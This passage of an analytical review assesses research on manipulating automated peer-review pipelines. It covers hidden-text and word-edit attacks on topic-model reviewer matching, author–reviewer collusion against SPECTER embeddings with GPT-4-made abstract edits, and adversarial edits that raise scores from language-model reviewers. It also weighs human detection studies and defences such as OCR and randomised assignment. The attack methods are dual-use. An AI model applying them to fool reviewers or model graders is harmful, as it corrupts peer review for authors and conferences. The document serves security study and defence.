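The paper calls the first two figures averages in one place and medians in another. They are probably medians, because single attacks changed from nine to 22,621 words, and a few very large values would raise an average. A simpler search that adjusted the topic mixture directly succeeded in 92.2% of cases but needed more than twice as many changes for each goal. Choosing all five reviewers was much harder, and worked for 65% of the targets with a median of 5,968 changed words.

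Visible text edits alone were far less effective. They succeeded in 40.75% of cases with the base budget and 67.13% with four times that budget. The larger budget allows 100 real references, 100 synonyms and 80 misspellings, which a reviewer might well find strange. The test included only targets that required at most 1,000 changes, so the rates for all targets would presumably be lower.

Hidden text nearly meets the condition of Theorem 2, but when the attack could use it, only 77.13% of attempts succeeded if the attacker calculated δ once. The success rate rose to 100% as the number of alternations increased. Larger budgets occasionally made the attack slightly less reliable, because bigger steps in each round caused more side effects.

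Most of these tests measure the ranking rather than the final assignment. At a real conference, other papers compete for the same reviewers, and some reviewers have conflicts of interest. In a separate simulation with 200 to 1,000 competing submissions, the attack's success rate declined slightly as submissions increased. The attacker can compensate by aiming for a wider margin. Committee size made little difference, with success rates between 98.00% and 98.92% for 100 to 500 reviewers.

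### Attacking a system the author can't see

An author normally has no access to the conference's topic model or the archives used to train it. But conferences usually publish their reviewers' names, and anyone can download the reviewers' papers. In the black-box test, the attacker trained surrogate models on such papers and edited the submission until the attack worked on all of them.

A single surrogate wasn't enough because LDA gives different results from one training run to the next, even on the same documents. With eight surrogates, the attack succeeded in up to 90% of cases when selecting a reviewer and up to 81% when rejecting one. For selection, 96% of the altered papers worked against at least four of eight target systems, but only 34% worked against all eight.

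The attacker didn't need the conference's own collection of papers. The success rate was 78.0% when the surrogates were trained on the same papers as the target and 82.8% when they had none in common. Eisenhofer and colleagues explain that models trained on the same papers already differ about as much as models trained on different ones.

The median number of changed words also rose from 1,990 with one surrogate to 7,556 with eight, almost the length of an average paper. The researchers used hidden text, which is the only way to make that many changes without rewriting the paper. The black-box results are therefore not evidence that an author could choose reviewers through small visible edits.

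### Reading the page instead of the file

When Eisenhofer and colleagues replaced Autobid's ordinary text extraction with optical character recognition (OCR), the attacks based on lookalike characters and hidden text failed completely, but the visible edits worked as well as before.

OCR took an average of 56 seconds per paper, compared with 0.14 seconds for ordinary extraction. For 10,000 submissions, that is about 156 hours of computing time instead of 23 minutes, but 20 computers sharing the work would finish in under eight hours. Since reviewer assignment happens once per submission round, the extra time seems acceptable. OCR would also remove the edits that produced the highest success rates.

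### What 21 researchers noticed

Eisenhofer and colleagues also tested whether people notice the edits. They recruited 21 security researchers, including 15 doctoral students and four postdocs. Seven participants had never reviewed a paper, and four had written at least ten reviews. Each participant chose one of seven papers and received either the original or a version altered within the base budget, without being told which. The altered papers contained visible text edits and lookalike characters, but no hidden text.

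The participants first wrote a short review and rated the paper's organisation, clarity, references, writing and formatting. The researchers then asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that an automated system had manipulated the paper. Participants couldn't change their reviews after seeing this question. The first stage therefore shows what readers notice unprompted, and the second shows how strongly the same readers suspect manipulation when asked directly.

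| Papers | Rated suspicious | Share | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| altered | 1 of 12 | 8% | 0.2% to 38% |
| original | 2 of 9 | 22% | 3% to 60% |

The one correct answer was partly luck, because the reader justified it by pointing to missing references and repetition, which the attack hadn't caused. In the first stage, the same reader had noticed some of the attack's edits, a misspelling and the generated text, but attributed them to poor writing rather than to a machine.

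The intervals are too wide to show that altered papers pass as ordinary, because readers may suspect hardly any of them or more than a third. Readers might flag altered papers anywhere from about 47 percentage points less often to 17 points more often than originals. These results are consistent with the claim in the paper's abstract that altered papers are often indistinguishable from genuine ones, but 21 readings can't establish it. The participants didn't compare the altered papers with the originals, so the study provides only indirect evidence that the edits preserved the scientific content.

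The highest success rates and the evidence from readers concern different edits:

| Edits allowed | Success with full knowledge of the system | Evidence from readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| unlimited hidden text | 99.7% | none |
| visible text edits, base budget | 40.75% of the easier targets | 21 readings, in which some edits were lookalike characters |
| visible text edits, four times the budget | 67.13% of the easier targets | none |

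Readers of the page won't see hidden text, so we would learn little about it from a reading study. The author still risks someone finding it another way, such as by copying a sentence from the PDF or using a screen reader, since the text is stored in a field meant for accessibility. An author who relies on visible edits can more easily deny intent, but will fail more than half the time at the base budget.

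### Matching papers by their abstracts

Newer assignment systems compare embeddings instead of topic shares. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2024) describes an attack on SPECTER, a neural network that large machine-learning conferences use to compare papers. SPECTER turns a title and abstract into a vector of 768 numbers. Its training places papers close together if one cites the other. The assignment system calculates the cosine similarity between the submission and each of a reviewer's past papers, then uses the mean or maximum as the reviewer's score.

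In this attack, an author and a reviewer work together. Many conferences let reviewers delete all but one paper from their profile, so the reviewer keeps only the one most similar to the submission. Suppose one of a reviewer's ten papers has a similarity of 0.9 to the submission and the others have 0.6. Deleting the other nine raises the mean similarity from 0.63 to 0.9.

The author then edits the abstract in two steps:

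- The first step adds background sentences about the subject of the reviewer's remaining paper. In one case, an abstract about combining language and image models gained a sentence on robots that search for objects in unfamiliar places. Together with the trimmed profile, this moved the reviewer from 101st place to first.
- The second step inserts up to ten keywords from the reviewer's paper, sometimes with a different meaning. For example, "manifold", a mathematical term in the reviewer's paper, became an ordinary adverb in the statement that something "has increased manifold".

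Hsieh and colleagues tested the attack on 3,218 papers and 7,900 reviewers from the 2023 NeurIPS conference. A version of GPT-4 made the edits without human help:

| Reviewer's rank before | Ranked first after | In the top five after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 90% | 98% |
| 101 | 74% | 93% |
| 501 | 60% | 83% |
| 1,001 | 48% | 67% |

In a smaller test, the researchers checked and corrected the edits themselves, and 23 of 25 reviewers still moved from 101st place into the top five. An author can also test an abstract in advance against the previous year's reviewers. Ranks among the 2022 and 2023 reviewers correlated at 0.62 to 0.93, depending on the starting rank.

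Hsieh and colleagues contrast their success rate of about 92% with the less than 70% that Eisenhofer and colleagues achieved without PDF tricks. But the attacker in Hsieh and colleagues' study has the reviewer's help, which makes a large difference. Trimming the reviewer's profile, with no change to the abstract, moved 41% of reviewers from 101st place into the top five. Editing only the abstract did so in 49% of cases when the system used the maximum similarity and 32% when it used the mean. These abstract-only rates are close to the 40.75% for visible edits in the earlier study. The tasks also differ in that Hsieh and colleagues' reviewers started from a higher relative position, 101st of 7,900 compared with sixth of 165, but an abstract offers much less room for edits than a whole paper.

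The reading study was larger and better controlled than the earlier one. Fifty-eight people who had a doctorate or were working towards one, all with recent reviewing experience, spent about ten minutes on each paper and wrote 116 short reviews. Of these, 67 were of papers with attacked abstracts and 49 were of papers whose abstracts GPT-4 had only paraphrased. A language model had rewritten both sets of abstracts, so any difference should come from the attack rather than the model's style.

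| Complaint about the abstract | Attacked | Paraphrased | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| doesn't match the paper | 24.2% | 6.3% | 0.03 |
| isn't coherent | 25.8% | 14.6% | 0.255 |

So readers did notice an effect of the attack. The difference in coherence isn't statistically significant, but a study of this size would detect a real difference that large only about 27% of the time. The researchers left the body of the paper unchanged, and an author could avoid some of the mismatches by also mentioning the added subject there. The researchers also inserted more keywords than in their main tests and didn't correct the abstracts by hand, so a careful author would probably attract fewer complaints.

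No participant suggested that anyone had acted in bad faith. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the questionnaire asked only about expertise, consistency and coherence. It did not ask readers whether they suspected manipulation, as the earlier study had. The result still supports the claim of deniability, since some readers made the same complaints about the paraphrased abstracts.

### Papers graded by language models

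Some reviewers now ask a language model to assess a paper, so authors could also try to fool that model. *Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small edits raise the scores these models give. GPT-4o and three other models rated papers submitted to the ICLR conference on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, usually from 1 to 10.

A whole paper has too many words for the attacker to test each one. The attacker therefore has the model write a review and looks for wording that the review shares with the paper. The attacker assumes that the model focused most on these passages and edits only them. The edits come from five existing attacks, including DeepWordBug, TextFooler and BERT-Attack.

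Between 71% and 92% of attempts succeeded, depending on the attack and the model, but an attempt only had to raise the total score for all eight qualities by one point to count as a success. The average rise was between 2.4 and 4.7 points, or roughly half a point per quality. Some of this may be luck, because the models' settings let their answers vary from run to run and the attack kept the best result from dozens of queries. An unaltered paper submitted that often would probably also gain a point now and then.

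Lin and colleagues also asked master's and doctoral students to find the edits. In the first task, the students saw an original paper and its altered version and had to say which was altered. In the second, they saw only an altered paper, were told the type of attack, and had to mark the affected paragraph. They could also answer that they couldn't tell.

The published accuracy figures must leave out those who couldn't tell, because for BERT-Attack the two shares add up to more than 100%. The study had 31 participants, but all the percentages fit 29 answers per attack, which gives these counts:

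| Attack | Couldn't tell which paper | Chose the right paper | Marked the right paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 16 of 29 | 8 of 13 | 24 of 25 |
| PuncAttack (punctuation inside words) | 12 of 29 | 15 of 17 | 18 of 26 |
| TextFooler (word swaps) | 13 of 29 | 10 of 16 | 7 of 27 |
| BERT-Attack (word swaps) | 21 of 29 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 26 |
| StyleAdv (sentences in biblical style) | 7 of 29 | 16 of 22 | 4 of 19 |

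Lin and colleagues call BERT-Attack the stealthiest because accuracy was at chance level, but that figure seems to come from only eight answers. The 21 students who couldn't tell and the 24 who marked the wrong paragraph are better evidence of its stealth. Whether students noticed misspellings depended heavily on the instructions. They often missed them when comparing two long papers, but nearly all who gave an answer found them once they knew to look for them.

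As with altered reviews, an edit that readers overlook can still change the meaning. In one example, BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery". The sentence still reads well but now makes the opposite claim. The researchers checked meaning with BERTScore, which has the weakness with opposites described earlier. It gave BERT-Attack's sentences a similarity of 0.98.

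Authors may not need covert edits against this kind of reviewer. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that having a language model rewrite a paper once, without trying to target the reviewer, raises the paper's score. Conference rules generally allow authors to use language models to improve their writing, so an author can disclose the rewrite.

### What conferences have changed

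The move to embeddings has made the attack by Eisenhofer and colleagues partly obsolete. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) describes semantic embeddings as increasingly common for matching. SPECTER uses the title and abstract, which authors type into a web form, so text hidden in the PDF doesn't reach it. But the form also allows a different attack, because the abstract an author enters there may differ from the one in the PDF that reviewers read.

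Some organisers have also stopped reviewers from bidding because colluding groups used bids to obtain each other's papers. According to Hsieh and colleagues, these include CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for language-processing conferences. This removes one route for collusion but makes the assignment depend more on text matching. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) points out that where bidding continues, a higher text-similarity score makes a colluding reviewer's bid more likely to succeed.

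Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah reported their attack to the operators of a conference platform, who have since added safeguards that a major AI conference has used. In *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, they recommend several measures, though they don't say which ones the conference adopted. One is to require reviewers to keep more papers in their profiles. With a minimum of ten papers, only 19% of the colluding reviewers reached the top five, but honest reviewers can't remove old papers on subjects they no longer work on. Another measure is to use the mean similarity instead of the maximum, although the maximum tends to give better matches for honest reviewers.

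Conferences can also assign reviewers partly at random. In a method that Jecmen and colleagues proposed in 2020, the organisers set a limit Q on the probability that any reviewer receives a particular paper. If Q is 0.5, a colluding reviewer gets the paper at most half the time, even if the author's edits put that reviewer in the top five 92% of the time.

Several conferences have used randomised assignment. Hsieh and colleagues say that it reduces match quality very little, while *Looking for Bidding Teammates* puts the loss at 5% to 15%. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, present a version that handles more than 20,000 papers and as many reviewers in under 20 minutes. It also makes two people who bid for each other's papers less likely to review them. That protection depends on bids, so it wouldn't guard against a pair who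 relied only on an edited abstract and a trimmed profile, although the limit on probabilities would still apply to them.
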